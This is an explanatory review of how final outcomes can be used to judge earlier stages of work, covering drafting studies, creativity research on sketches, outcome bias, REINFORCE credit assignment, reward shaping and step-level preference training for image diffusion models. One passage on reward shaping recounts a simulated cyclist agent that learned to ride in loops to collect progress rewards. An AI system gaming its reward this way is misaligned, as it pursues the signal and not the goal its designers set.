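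A language model scored the drafts against a detailed list of economic points, such as whether the student had explained that consumers and producers share the burden of a tax. The list did not cover prose quality. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of the model's judgements. Scores rose between drafts by an average of 23 percentage points when the assistants had AI suggestions and 17 points when they did not. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the benefit of the suggestions at half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

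It isn't clear which feature of the comments made the difference. Assistants with AI suggestions wrote 286 words per essay, compared with 157 for those without them, and their comments were also more specific and less likely to give away the answer. Since every student received comments on a first draft, the trial can't show whether early comments work better than late ones, or whether comments on ideas should come before comments on sentences.

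The students also took a test after handing in their revisions. Those who had received the AI-assisted comments did not do significantly better on it, even though their essays had improved more. Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gave them too little practice with each economic idea.

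## Do drawings and designs that end well look good along the way?

A teacher who reads a first draft often has to guess how good the finished essay will be. She can guess well only if good essays tend to come from drafts that already look good, or at least have some feature she can recognize. Psychologists have studied this mostly with drawings and designs, because a camera can record every stage of a drawing and a judge can take in each one at a glance.

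In one study, researchers chose 20 drawings based on artists' ratings of the finished versions, ten that scored as highly creative and ten that scored lower. They then asked artists and nonartists to rate the quality of each drawing at successive stages of completion, and compared how steeply the ratings rose as the drawings developed.

Both artists' and nonartists' ratings rose less steeply for the drawings that ended up highly creative, although artists associated quality with originality and nonartists valued realism. The researchers suggested that less creative drawings develop steadily and incrementally, while more creative ones develop less predictably.

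But a shallow slope does not imply an unpredictable path. For example, judges might rate two drawings out of ten at five stages, giving the first 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8, and the second 7, 4, 8, 9 and 7. The same straight line, rising from 6 to 8, best fits both sets of ratings, even though the first drawing improved steadily and the second got worse twice. To show that creative drawings develop less predictably, researchers would have to measure how far the ratings stray from the line.

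The slope may also be shallow because the drawings looked good from the start. Suppose the fitted line for the creative drawings runs from 6 to 8, and the line for the others from 3 to 7. The creative drawings improve less, but they are ahead throughout, and their lead is largest at the beginning. Someone who chose the better-looking unfinished drawing would usually pick the creative one. If the creative drawings ended with quality ratings at least as high as the others', their shallower line must have started higher. They probably did end at least as high in the artists' ratings, since artists had also chosen which drawings counted as creative.

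A strong beginning is a less likely explanation for the shallow slope in the nonartists' ratings. A highly original drawing may never become very realistic, so people who value realism might see little improvement however well the artist was doing. The nonartists' ratings could therefore have risen little because the finished drawings disappointed them, even if the artists' ratings rose little because they already liked the early stages.

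The researchers also divided the drawings by whether nonartists considered them creative when finished, and the slopes of the two groups did not differ. They inferred that nonartists' choices didn't reflect any meaningful feature of the artistic process. But with only 20 drawings, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the slope is only one feature of a process. Still, the result suggests that whether a drawing's path predicts its success depends on who judges the finished drawing.

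Such judges might well disagree about Henri Matisse's *Large Reclining Nude*. He photographed more than twenty states of the painting over almost six months in 1935, according to Australia's National Art School. It began as a fairly timid picture of a woman on a bed and became bold and extremely simplified. The Art Institute of Chicago says he reworked the composition at least 20 times on the same canvas, so each new state replaced the one before.

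Over the six months, a viewer who valued realism might have thought the painting was getting worse, while one who valued originality might have thought it was getting better. Either could also misjudge the process from the finished painting, which looks spontaneous. The photographs of the earlier states are black and white, so anyone using them to rate those states couldn't judge the colour.

### Early composition and late composition

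The specific features of a half-finished design might be better clues to how it will turn out than its overall quality. In *Sketches from a Design Process*, Jaarsveld and van Leeuwen (2005) had novice designers make a series of sketches while inventing a logo for a new soft drink brand. The researchers recorded the objects in each sketch, their details and the overall arrangement.

Most of the novices worked in two stages, first introducing new objects and changing both the details and the arrangement, then mainly changing the arrangement. A minority produced better designs and made most of their changes to the overall composition at the beginning. None of the participants followed such a strategy consciously.

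Publishers similarly settle a book's structure before anyone corrects its sentences. If the pattern is reliable, a teacher looking at a student's half-finished logo should worry less about crude details than about an unsettled arrangement.

However, the art critics in this study scored only the finished logos. The designers scored their own sketches, and those scores reflected the stages of the process. So the study can't show whether a critic would have preferred the eventual winners' sketches halfway through. The designers' scores also don't show how good the sketches were by anyone else's standards, since a designer may rate a sketch highly because it solves the problem she is working on at that moment.

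It is also unclear whether the early changes are why the better designs turned out better. Arranging the whole logo first may help, because the designer then draws every detail to fit its place. But a designer with a good eye may notice a bad composition sooner, and would have made a better logo in any order. Or she may have started with a clear idea and had little to rearrange later.

A more recent study found no single best route. Lazar-Kurz and Brown (2025), in *Trajectories of the Creative Process*, asked 37 graphic design students to create an advertisement for a fictional business and hand in a draft every day for a week. The researchers identified four types of path, based on whether a student began with a plan for the whole advertisement or only the kernel of an idea, and whether the drafts then developed in a linear way.

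Lazar-Kurz and Brown also examined the novelty, quality and style of the final advertisements, and concluded that several routes can lead to similar levels of novelty. So if a student abandons a layout the day after making it, a teacher has no good reason to expect the final advertisement to be less original.

The study had only about nine students on average for each of the four types of path, 37 in all, so it could have missed real differences. Novelty also differs from success, since an advertisement can be highly original and sell nothing. That may partly explain why these results look different from those of the logo study, in which the critics' scores separated the better designs from the rest. The two studies also classified paths differently. A designer who fixes the composition on the first day could still develop the details in a linear or a nonlinear way.

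### Did Picasso's sketches get closer to *Guernica*?

Some psychologists have argued that creative people can't tell whether they are making progress, however skilled they are. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed a theory of creativity called blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce variations on an idea without knowing which will prove useful, then keep the ones that do. Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's main advocate in psychology, looked for evidence in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, his 1937 mural about the bombing of a Basque town.

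On the other side were psychologists such as Robert Weisberg, who saw creativity as a systematic and logical search. If Picasso's expertise guided him steadily, each sketch of a figure should look more like the painted version than the one before, whereas if he worked by trial and error, the sketches should vary without steadily getting closer. At least one sketch clearly strayed, showing the mother carrying her dead child up a ladder that Picasso left out of the mural.

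*An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) describes how Simonton tested this on all 45 numbered and dated sketches. He isolated the individual figures, which gave him 79 images, and asked judges to arrange them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. The judges largely agreed on an order, but Picasso's later sketches showed little tendency to be closer to the final version than his earlier ones.

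There were only five judges, and Simonton was one of them, as Gabora (2007) noted in *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian*. But he also included two opponents of the theory and two neutral judges. The reliability of their combined ranking was 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This overstates how closely the individual judges agreed, because averaging five rankings cancels out many of their differences. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.85 with five judges implies an average correlation of only about 0.53 between pairs of judges.

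Gabora, a psychologist who rejects the theory, suspected that the judges had grown tired. She had given the same task to her creativity class, who needed well over an hour to put the 79 images in order. She thought people would eventually stop caring exactly where each sketch belonged, and that the resulting errors could make steady progress look erratic. But if the judges' errors were independent, a combined ranking with a reliability of 0.85 would weaken a real trend by only about 8%, so fatigue alone could hardly have hidden a strong one.

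Gabora also objects, as do Weisberg and Hass, that Picasso moved between different parts of the painting. If he had nearly settled one figure and then began sketching another, the new sketch would look like a step backwards although he had lost nothing. This objection is fair when the 79 images are treated as a single sequence, but Simonton reported the same wandering within the sketches for individual figures, which switching between figures can't explain.

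The more serious problem is that the judges, who could see how *Guernica* turned out, ranked the sketches by their progress towards it rather than by their quality. A superb drawing of the mother on her ladder would rank low because Picasso later dropped the idea. The experiment can therefore show whether his sketches looked increasingly like *Guernica*, but not whether they looked good along the way.

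Even a sketch that leaves no trace in the painting may have helped the artist. Gabora imagines that drawing the mother with her dead child showed Picasso what effect the subject would have, changed his idea of the whole painting, and led to further thoughts, including the ladder, and eventually to the version he used. The ladder would look like a detour in the sketches, but he might not have reached the final version without it. This account is plausible, though we can't confirm it from the sketches.

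The answer also depends on which features one compares. A later commentator re-examined the sketches, added the Studio sketches that Picasso made for his first plan for the mural, and agreed that he had backtracked. The figures in *Guernica* are radically different from those in the first plan, but the mural drew on that plan's composition and theme in a completely reimagined form. A judge who compared only the figures would miss this continuity. Gabora also suspects that *Guernica* is unusual, and that successive drafts of a song or a novel would converge more obviously.

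Both sides had connected the sketches to a larger argument about whether creativity works like natural selection. Gabora objected that evidence of backtracking could not settle this, since other processes also produce it and natural selection doesn't require it. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) later conceded that he had been wrong to call Campbell's theory Darwinian and to treat "blind" variations as random, though he still defends the theory.

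His newer version includes a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here *p* is the probability that the person thinks of the idea at the start, *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three range from 0 to 1. An idea with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5 scores about 0.4. If the person had been almost sure it would work, with *v* = 0.9, the same idea would score only about 0.08.

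On this definition, nobody who has a highly creative idea can know beforehand that it will succeed. That may be a sensible way to use the word "creative", but it makes creative work unpredictable partly by definition. To find out how much people can foresee, researchers have to ask them to predict which of their ideas will turn out best and then check the results.

### Choosing which idea to develop

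In *When silver is gold*, Berg (2019) ran five experiments in which participants worked on problems such as designing a new piece of fitness equipment or keeping people awake in self-driving cars. According to Walsh's (2019) article for Stanford's business school, they typically thought of three ideas, ranked them by promise and developed one into a final proposal. Separate experts and consumers rated how creative the proposals were.

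When participants spent only a little time developing ideas, their rankings proved correct. When they spent longer, the idea they had ranked second tended to end up the most creative. So the better choice depended on how much work remained, as it does with a sprawling draft.

For their second choices to do best, participants must have consistently overrated something in their favourites or underrated something in the runners-up. Poor guessing alone would not produce this pattern. If participants had ranked their ideas at random, all three ranks would have done equally well on average. If their rankings had been partly right, the first choice would still have done best, though by a smaller margin.

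Walsh reports that independent raters judged the second-ranked ideas more abstract than the first-ranked ones. Berg argues that people undervalue an abstract idea because it doesn't yet have enough detail to show how original or useful it could become. A concrete idea is more developed, so its strengths are easier to see, but it may have less room to improve.

To test this explanation, Berg had some participants ask themselves why an idea was good, and others how it was good. Earlier research had found that "why" questions encourage more abstract thinking. Participants who asked "why" were better at picking out their most promising idea. This is stronger evidence than the difference in abstractness alone, because Berg changed how people thought and then saw their choices change.

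The experiments don't justify always choosing the runner-up. Each participant developed only one of the three ideas, so the experiments compared people who finished their first choice with other people who finished their second. This shows which rank did better on average, but any particular person's favourite may still have been their best idea. The participants also chose among only three or four ideas. Berg expects the best idea in a longer list to be somewhere in the top half but below first place, which is much less useful to someone choosing among 20 ideas.

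Berg recommends choosing a concrete idea when time is short. With more time, he suggests developing both a safe idea and a riskier one, starting with the riskier one so that the safe one doesn't limit the person's thinking. He also advises people to keep an abstract idea to themselves until it is more concrete, since others may not see its potential. The architects who showed clients rough sketches wanted to start a discussion and have the clients suggest changes, whereas Berg has in mind someone who needs to win support.

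### Good middles and good makers

A judge can predict how a drawing will end from any feature that tends to accompany good endings, whether or not it causes them. Berg's participants could do this to some extent, since the ideas they thought least promising were seldom the best. The early composition changes in the logo study might be another useful sign, but researchers found them by looking back over designs whose scores they already had. In a proper test, new judges would pick the likely winners from half-finished logos before any critic saw the final versions.

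Such a test should also include work that people gave up. Studies that start with finished drawings leave out those that looked promising halfway through but that the artist then abandoned or ruined. If there were many of these, looking good halfway through would be a worse predictor of a good result than the finished drawings suggest.

Causes are harder to establish because the same person usually produces both the intermediate stages and the final work. The psychologists Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi watched art students arrange objects and draw a still life. Students whose drawings judges considered highly creative had explored more before and during drawing, for example by rearranging the objects or changing tools more often. Students who explored more also had more successful careers after art school. Exploring may have improved their drawings, but curious and committed students might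 explore more, draw better and persist longer in a difficult profession. If so, telling a less committed student to rearrange the objects might have no effect.

The logo, advertisement and *Guernica* studies followed each person's work to a single ending, so they can't separate the effect of a half-finished drawing from the skill of the person who made it. To do that, researchers could give copies of each half-finished drawing to several artists and have judges rate all the results. If some drawings led to better results whoever finished them, the drawings themselves must have made a difference. If the results depended mainly on who finished them, a promising half-finished drawing would mostly have been a sign of a good artist.

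## When does the final result give an earlier stage the right signal?

Having several artists finish copies of one drawing would be a way to estimate its expected final quality, for which reinforcement learning has a standard symbol:

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

Here *s* is the state, meaning everything the process has available at some point, such as an assignment and a set of notes. The action *a* is the next step, such as writing a particular draft from those notes. *R* is the reward for the final product, *E* means the average over everything that could happen after that step, and the vertical bar means "given". So Q is the average final reward, given the state and the step taken from it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same definition for half-denoised images in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*.

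### A rough draft against a polished one

Suppose a student could write either of two drafts from the same notes, and marks run from 0 to 10. Draft A is rough and would get a 3 as it stands. With probability q, she finds the right argument while revising it and the final essay gets a 10. Otherwise it gets a 4. Draft B is polished and would get a 5 as it stands, and after revision it always gets a 6.

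Draft A's expected final quality is 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q, and Draft B's is 6. So Draft A is better on average when q is greater than 1/3.

A teacher who compares finished essays in pairs and applies each verdict to the drafts they came from will get a different answer. An essay from draft A beats one from draft B only if it ends at 10, so A wins most comparisons only when q is greater than 1/2. A teacher who judges the drafts as if they were finished compares 3 with 5 and prefers B, even if draft A always ends at 10.

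| Chance q | Expected final quality of A | Expected final quality of B | Better on average | Wins most comparisons | Better as it stands |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | B | B | B |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6 | A | B | B |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 | A | A | B |

When q is 0.4, draft A loses by two marks in 60% of the comparisons and wins by four marks in the other 40%. The verdicts record who won but not by how much. Whether there are 1,000 comparisons or a million, about 60% will favour B, so collecting more only makes the teacher more confident in B, even though its average mark is lower.

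The student may care only about getting the 5 she needs to pass, not about her average mark. In that case she should choose B, which always passes, but the reward should be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With that reward, the expected final quality is q for A and 1 for B, so Q also favours B.

The probability q depends on the reviser as well as the draft. A novice who finds the argument one time in five would average 5.2 from draft A, and should start from B. An expert who finds it three times in five would average 7.6, and should start from A. If a teacher had to recommend one draft to a class with equal numbers of novices and experts, A would give the higher class average, 6.4, but the novices would average 0.8 marks less than they would from B.

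### Judging a decision by its luck

Suppose the teacher knows that q is 0.4. The student starts from draft A, and the essay ends at 4. She chose the draft with the better average and was unlucky. If the teacher now thinks worse of her choice, he shows outcome bias, which is letting a result change one's judgement of a decision when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality.

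In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants read versions in which the operation succeeded and versions in which the man died, placed far apart in the questionnaire.

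On average, participants rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. They rated the success higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failure higher in 9%. In the rest they gave both the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer, so the design probably made the effect look smaller. When the researchers asked eight participants whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated the successes higher.

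Participants might have suspected that the doctor knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. Forty people rated decisions from −30 to 30. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200, which averaged 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

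In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. This time each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

| Average rating from −3 to 3 | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician decided, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient decided, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
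| Physician decided, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient decided, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect is clearly real, at least for this case. There is less evidence that people show it against their own principles. Most participants in the 2023 study thought people should consider the outcome, while 44 said people definitely or probably should not. Those 44 also rated successes higher (1.71 to 0.96), but they are a small group.

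Outcomes can also be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result may suggest a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that results can teach people about unknown odds. For example, draws from a deck of unknown composition show roughly how many of its cards are red, while draws from an ordinary deck, with each card put back, show nothing new. Which studies demonstrate a bias is disputed, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling that question.

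A developer who trains a system on results usually doesn't know q, as with an unknown deck, and every finished essay gives him a little evidence about it. Using results to learn about q is not outcome bias. Outcome bias also doesn't explain why copied verdicts favour draft B when q is 0.4, because luck averages out over a million comparisons and the preference for B remains.

### Why every step can receive the same reward

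REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, is the simplest way to train a policy from results. It gives every step in a trajectory the whole final reward as credit, even steps that did no good, so it seems to ignore credit assignment. The strongest defence of outcome rewards is that this credit is correct on average, and the proof is short.

Let p(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces the trajectory τ, and R(τ) its final reward. The average reward is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each reward multiplied by its probability:

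J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

A model has a large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them to increase J. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate at which something changes as they change. They affect which trajectories occur, but not the reward of any particular trajectory. Since ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p, the rate of change of J is

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

This is again an average over trajectories, so a developer can estimate it by running the model and looking at the results. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, then

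∇J = E[R ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + R ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + …]

with one term for every step. Chance events outside the model's control, such as what a web search returns, also affect the probability of a trajectory. But they don't depend on the adjustable numbers, so they drop out.

Each step's term contains the same final reward R. Across all trajectories that include a given action a in a given state s, the factor ∇log π(a | s) is the same, while R varies with what happens later. The average of R over these trajectories is Q(s, a), by definition. So using the final reward in a step's term has the same effect, on average, as using that step's own expected final reward, which makes the estimate unbiased.

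The method's estimates have high variance, which means that they scatter widely around the correct average. Suppose a program chooses the rough draft with probability p = 1/2, and q is 0.4. Increasing p would raise the average mark at a rate of 0.4, the difference between the rough draft's average of 6.4 and the polished draft's 6. To estimate this rate from a single essay, the method multiplies the final mark by 1/p = 2 if the draft was rough and by −1/(1 − p) = −2 if it was polished. A rough draft that ends at 10 gives an estimate of 20, one that ends at 4 gives 8, and a polished draft gives −12. These estimates occur 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, so they average exactly 0.4, although none of them is close to 0.4.

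Their standard deviation is about 13. The program would need roughly 4,300 essays to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.2, which is still half the size of what it is trying to measure.

Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every mark greatly reduces the number of essays the program needs. If it subtracts the overall average of 6.2, the three estimates become 7.6, −4.4 and 0.4. The estimate is still 0.4 on average, because the subtraction lowers estimates from rough drafts by as much as it raises those from polished ones, and the two kinds of draft are equally common. But the program now needs only about 430 essays for the same precision. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best baseline under suitable conditions is the expected reward for the prompt. Some methods train a second neural network to estimate it, which can take a lot of computation.

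A baseline doesn't remove the noise from other steps in the same trajectory, so a draft's credit still varies with luck in the revision and proofreading. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes REINFORCE's high variance to this shared credit. Zhang estimates that each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task with a right-or-wrong result than in a single-turn task.

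Another option is to use a prediction of the final result, made soon after the step, instead of the actual result, as if an experienced teacher read a draft and guessed its final mark. This removes the effect of luck in the later stages. But *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that inaccurate predictions introduce bias, an error that doesn't average out.

Theorists disagree less than they first appear to about how much harder it is to learn from results alone. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from results is statistically no harder than learning from labelled steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. This means the extra data needed can't double with every added step, which would require about a million times as much data for 20 steps. But it could still grow with the square of the number of steps, which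 would require 400 times as much. The proof also assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations that matter.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a model that learns to check chains of reasoning. A label that marks only the final answer as wrong doesn't show which of the *n* steps caused the error. In this analysis, labels on the final answers require about n/ln n times as many examples as labels on the steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

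### What the defence assumes

The proof uses the reward's numerical value, so copying the final mark back to every step is sound on average. This may not be true if a developer replaces the marks with wins and losses, because the method will then correctly raise the share of wins, which is a different goal. When q is 0.4, that means writing more polished drafts.

The difference disappears when each result can only be right or wrong. If draft A leads to a right answer more often than draft B, it also wins more of the comparisons that produce a winner. The trouble arises when results can succeed to different degrees, as with essays, research reports or travel plans.

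*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how serious the problem can become when a model has many strategies for answering questions. Suppose one strategy scores 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, another scores 0, 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The third has the highest total but is not the best on any question, and a voting rule equivalent to standard preference training picks the first.

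Their general theorem covers every method that learns only from comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free data. For some goals, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the shortfall may be much smaller for ordinary goals. Numerical scores, even noisy ones, are enough to avoid this shortfall in the long run. Zhao and colleagues think comparisons particularly discourage robust strategies such as going back to check one's work, which is often unnecessary but occasionally prevents a wrong answer.

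People can put a number on how much they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. One pair got 6.34 because the worse answer was an error code, and another got 0.13 because both answers were accurate and one was slightly more formal. A plain comparison would have recorded one win for each pair. The labellers reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner.

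A model trained on these prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is partly to be expected, since only the first model had seen any prices. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on separate tests of answer quality. However, the prices were hypothetical.

The proof also averages over trajectories from the current policy, so the policy has to keep producing both kinds of draft. If q is 0.4, the first three rough drafts will all end at 4 about 22% of the time. If the program then stops producing rough drafts, it will get no more results to correct for that bad luck.

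Records of other people's work are less reliable than fresh attempts, because the writers may have chosen their drafts for reasons that also affected the results. Zhang constructs an extreme case, adapted here to essays. Half of a group of writers always write rough drafts, the other half always write polished ones, and every essay succeeds. If the rough-draft writers would have failed with polished drafts, while the others would have succeeded either way, then rough drafts are better on average. If instead the polished-draft writers would have failed with rough drafts, while the others would have succeeded either way, then rough drafts are worse on average. The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help us tell which is true.

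The later stages must also be the same in training and in use. A drafting model trained with a novice reviser, for whom q is 0.2, will learn to write polished drafts. If the developer then replaces the novice with an expert, for whom q is 0.6, the system will keep producing essays worth 6 when it could average 7.6.

Training both models together may not solve this. If the drafting model writes a rough draft with probability p, the average mark is 6 + p(6q − 2). As long as q is below 1/3, this falls as p rises, so the drafting model learns to write fewer rough drafts. The mark rises with q at a rate of 6p, so the reviser's training signal to get better at revising rough drafts weakens as they become rarer. The pair can settle at an average mark of 6, although a skilled reviser working on rough drafts might get close to 10. Each model's signal is correct given what the other is doing, but neither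 signal reflects what they could achieve if both changed.

Finally, the score has to reflect everything the stage is meant to do. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on inspecting multi-stage processes, points out that a learner who sees only results can test a step only by how it changes those results.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes down its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning succeeded. It gives a formula for the least that these thoughts must reveal about which steps were correct. This minimum is the initial uncertainty about the result, minus both the model's remaining error and the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were correct.

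For example, a result that is equally likely to be right or wrong has an uncertainty of one bit. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its errors account for about 0.08 bits of that. If the correctness of the steps fully determines the result, the thoughts must contain at least 0.92 bits about the steps. But if knowing whether each step is correct would still leave 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the result, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.02 bits, and the model could predict results almost perfectly while its thoughts reveal almost nothing about the steps.

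### Early rewards that cancel out

Learning from the final result alone is slow, so developers often add rewards for apparent progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping can change what the system learns to do. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, because it was rewarded each time it headed towards the goal and not penalized when it turned away.

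In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1, and the extra reward is just the change in potential. A cyclist who rides in a loop loses as much on the way back as it gained on the way out.

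When the extra rewards along a trajectory are added up, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for a process with an end, only the first and last potentials remain:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Here *N* is the number of steps. The system's actions don't affect the first potential. If the last potential is zero, shaping therefore changes the total by the same amount for every trajectory from the same start, so the policy that was best before shaping is still best.

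The last potential has to be zero. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the system learns to prefer the worse ending.

Suppose a teacher uses the two drafts' current marks as their potentials and gives the blank page and the finished essay a potential of zero. Writing draft A earns the student 3. Revising it then earns 10 − 3 or 4 − 3, so the total is 10 or 4, as before. Writing draft B earns 5 and revising it earns 6 − 5, for a total of 6. If the teacher gave the 3 and the 5 as bonuses and never subtracted them, draft A would be the better choice only when q was greater than 2/3.

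Potentials based on looks do no lasting harm here, but they don't help either, because the early reward favours the polished draft and the later reward has to correct for that. A better potential for each state would be its expected final quality. When q is 0.4 and the student is equally likely to write either draft, this is 6.2 before she starts, 6.4 after draft A and 6 after draft B. Writing draft A then earns an immediate reward of 0.2, and writing draft B loses 0.2. Researchers call this a step's "advantage", meaning the expected final quality after the step minus the average for the state in which it was taken. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as optimal rewards for steps when a developer can check results or restart the process from intermediate points.

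In practice, nobody knows the expected final quality exactly. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged may also fail to help the system find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the usefulness of shaping depends on the learner's initial values and the size of the original rewards. They also found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective.

The guarantee also applies only to a learner trained on the total reward from all stages. If one model writes the draft, another revises it, and each receives only the reward for its own stage, the drafting model's reward leaves out the later correction. With the teacher's potentials, that reward would be 3 for a rough draft and 5 for a polished one, so the model would learn to write polished drafts even if every rough draft ended at 10.

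## What goes wrong when a verdict on an image is applied to every step that made it?

A program can save every half-finished image it makes and finish it again as often as a researcher likes, so image generators are a good place to test what happens when developers copy back a final verdict. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to remove noise. To train one, a developer mixes random noise into a finished image:

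xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the finished image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises from 0 to about 1,000, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost all noise. The model receives the noisy image, *t* and a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise.

To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each denoising step it predicts the noise, and removing it all at once would give a guess at the finished image. Early guesses are very blurry, so the program moves only part of the way towards the guess, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Twenty steps are often enough. Because *t* counts down, the early steps have high values of *t*.

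### Layout first, details later

As noise increases, it hides small features before large ones, because it averages out over a large area but not over a few pixels. Early steps, while the image is still very noisy, can therefore determine roughly where a cat and a dog go, but their whiskers can only form later. Researchers generally agree that early steps determine layout and late steps determine detail.

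One way to test this is to train only some of the steps. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports such an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model. The aesthetic score in the table is another model's rating of how attractive an image is, regardless of the prompt. GenEval checks whether the image shows the objects, numbers, colours and positions the prompt specified.

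| Steps trained | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 5.468 | 42.56 |
| Earliest (*t* = 750–950) | 5.853 | 48.28 |
| *t* = 500–700 | 5.742 | 44.44 |
| *t* = 250–450 | 5.527 | 43.00 |
| Latest (*t* = 0–200) | 5.434 | 40.11 |
| All | 5.945 | 48.39 |

Training only the earliest steps improved GenEval almost as much as training all of them, which makes sense if those steps settle the layout. The results give less support to the claim that late steps settle the details. If they do, training them should have made the images more attractive, but the aesthetic score fell slightly. That score may depend more on composition and colour than on fine details such as whiskers.

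### Copying one verdict to every step

In 2023, two groups of researchers adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on preference pairs, to diffusion models. Their methods, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, both start from two finished images for the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and apply that label to every denoising step.

Let *w* mark the winning image and *l* the losing one, and let *c* be the prompt. For one step of the winning image, define

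ρʷ = log [p_θ(xʷₜ₋₁ | xʷₜ, c) / p_ref(xʷₜ₋₁ | xʷₜ, c)]

The numerator is the probability that the model in training would go from the noisy image xʷₜ to the slightly cleaner xʷₜ₋₁. The denominator is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. So ρʷ is positive if training has made this step more likely. With ρˡ defined in the same way for the losing image, training minimizes the loss

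L = −E[log σ(βρʷ − βρˡ)]

where *E* is the average over pairs and steps, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. At first the two models are identical, so ρʷ and ρˡ are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises βρʷ − βρˡ to 2, the loss falls to 0.13. The model can achieve this by making the winner's steps more likely and the loser's less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether xʷₜ₋₁ is a better intermediate image than xˡₜ₋₁.

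D3PO takes its steps from images the model has just made. Diffusion-DPO usually can't, because it learns from a stored collection of finished images whose intermediate stages were not saved. As Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Diffusion-DPO instead creates substitutes by adding noise to the finished images, and these may not match the steps that actually produced the images.

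Kim and colleagues try to get closer to the real steps by training one model on winning images and another on losing ones. At each step, they use the first model's prediction as an example to follow and the second's as an example to avoid. They report better results than with the substitutes, but both models' predictions still depend on verdicts on finished images.

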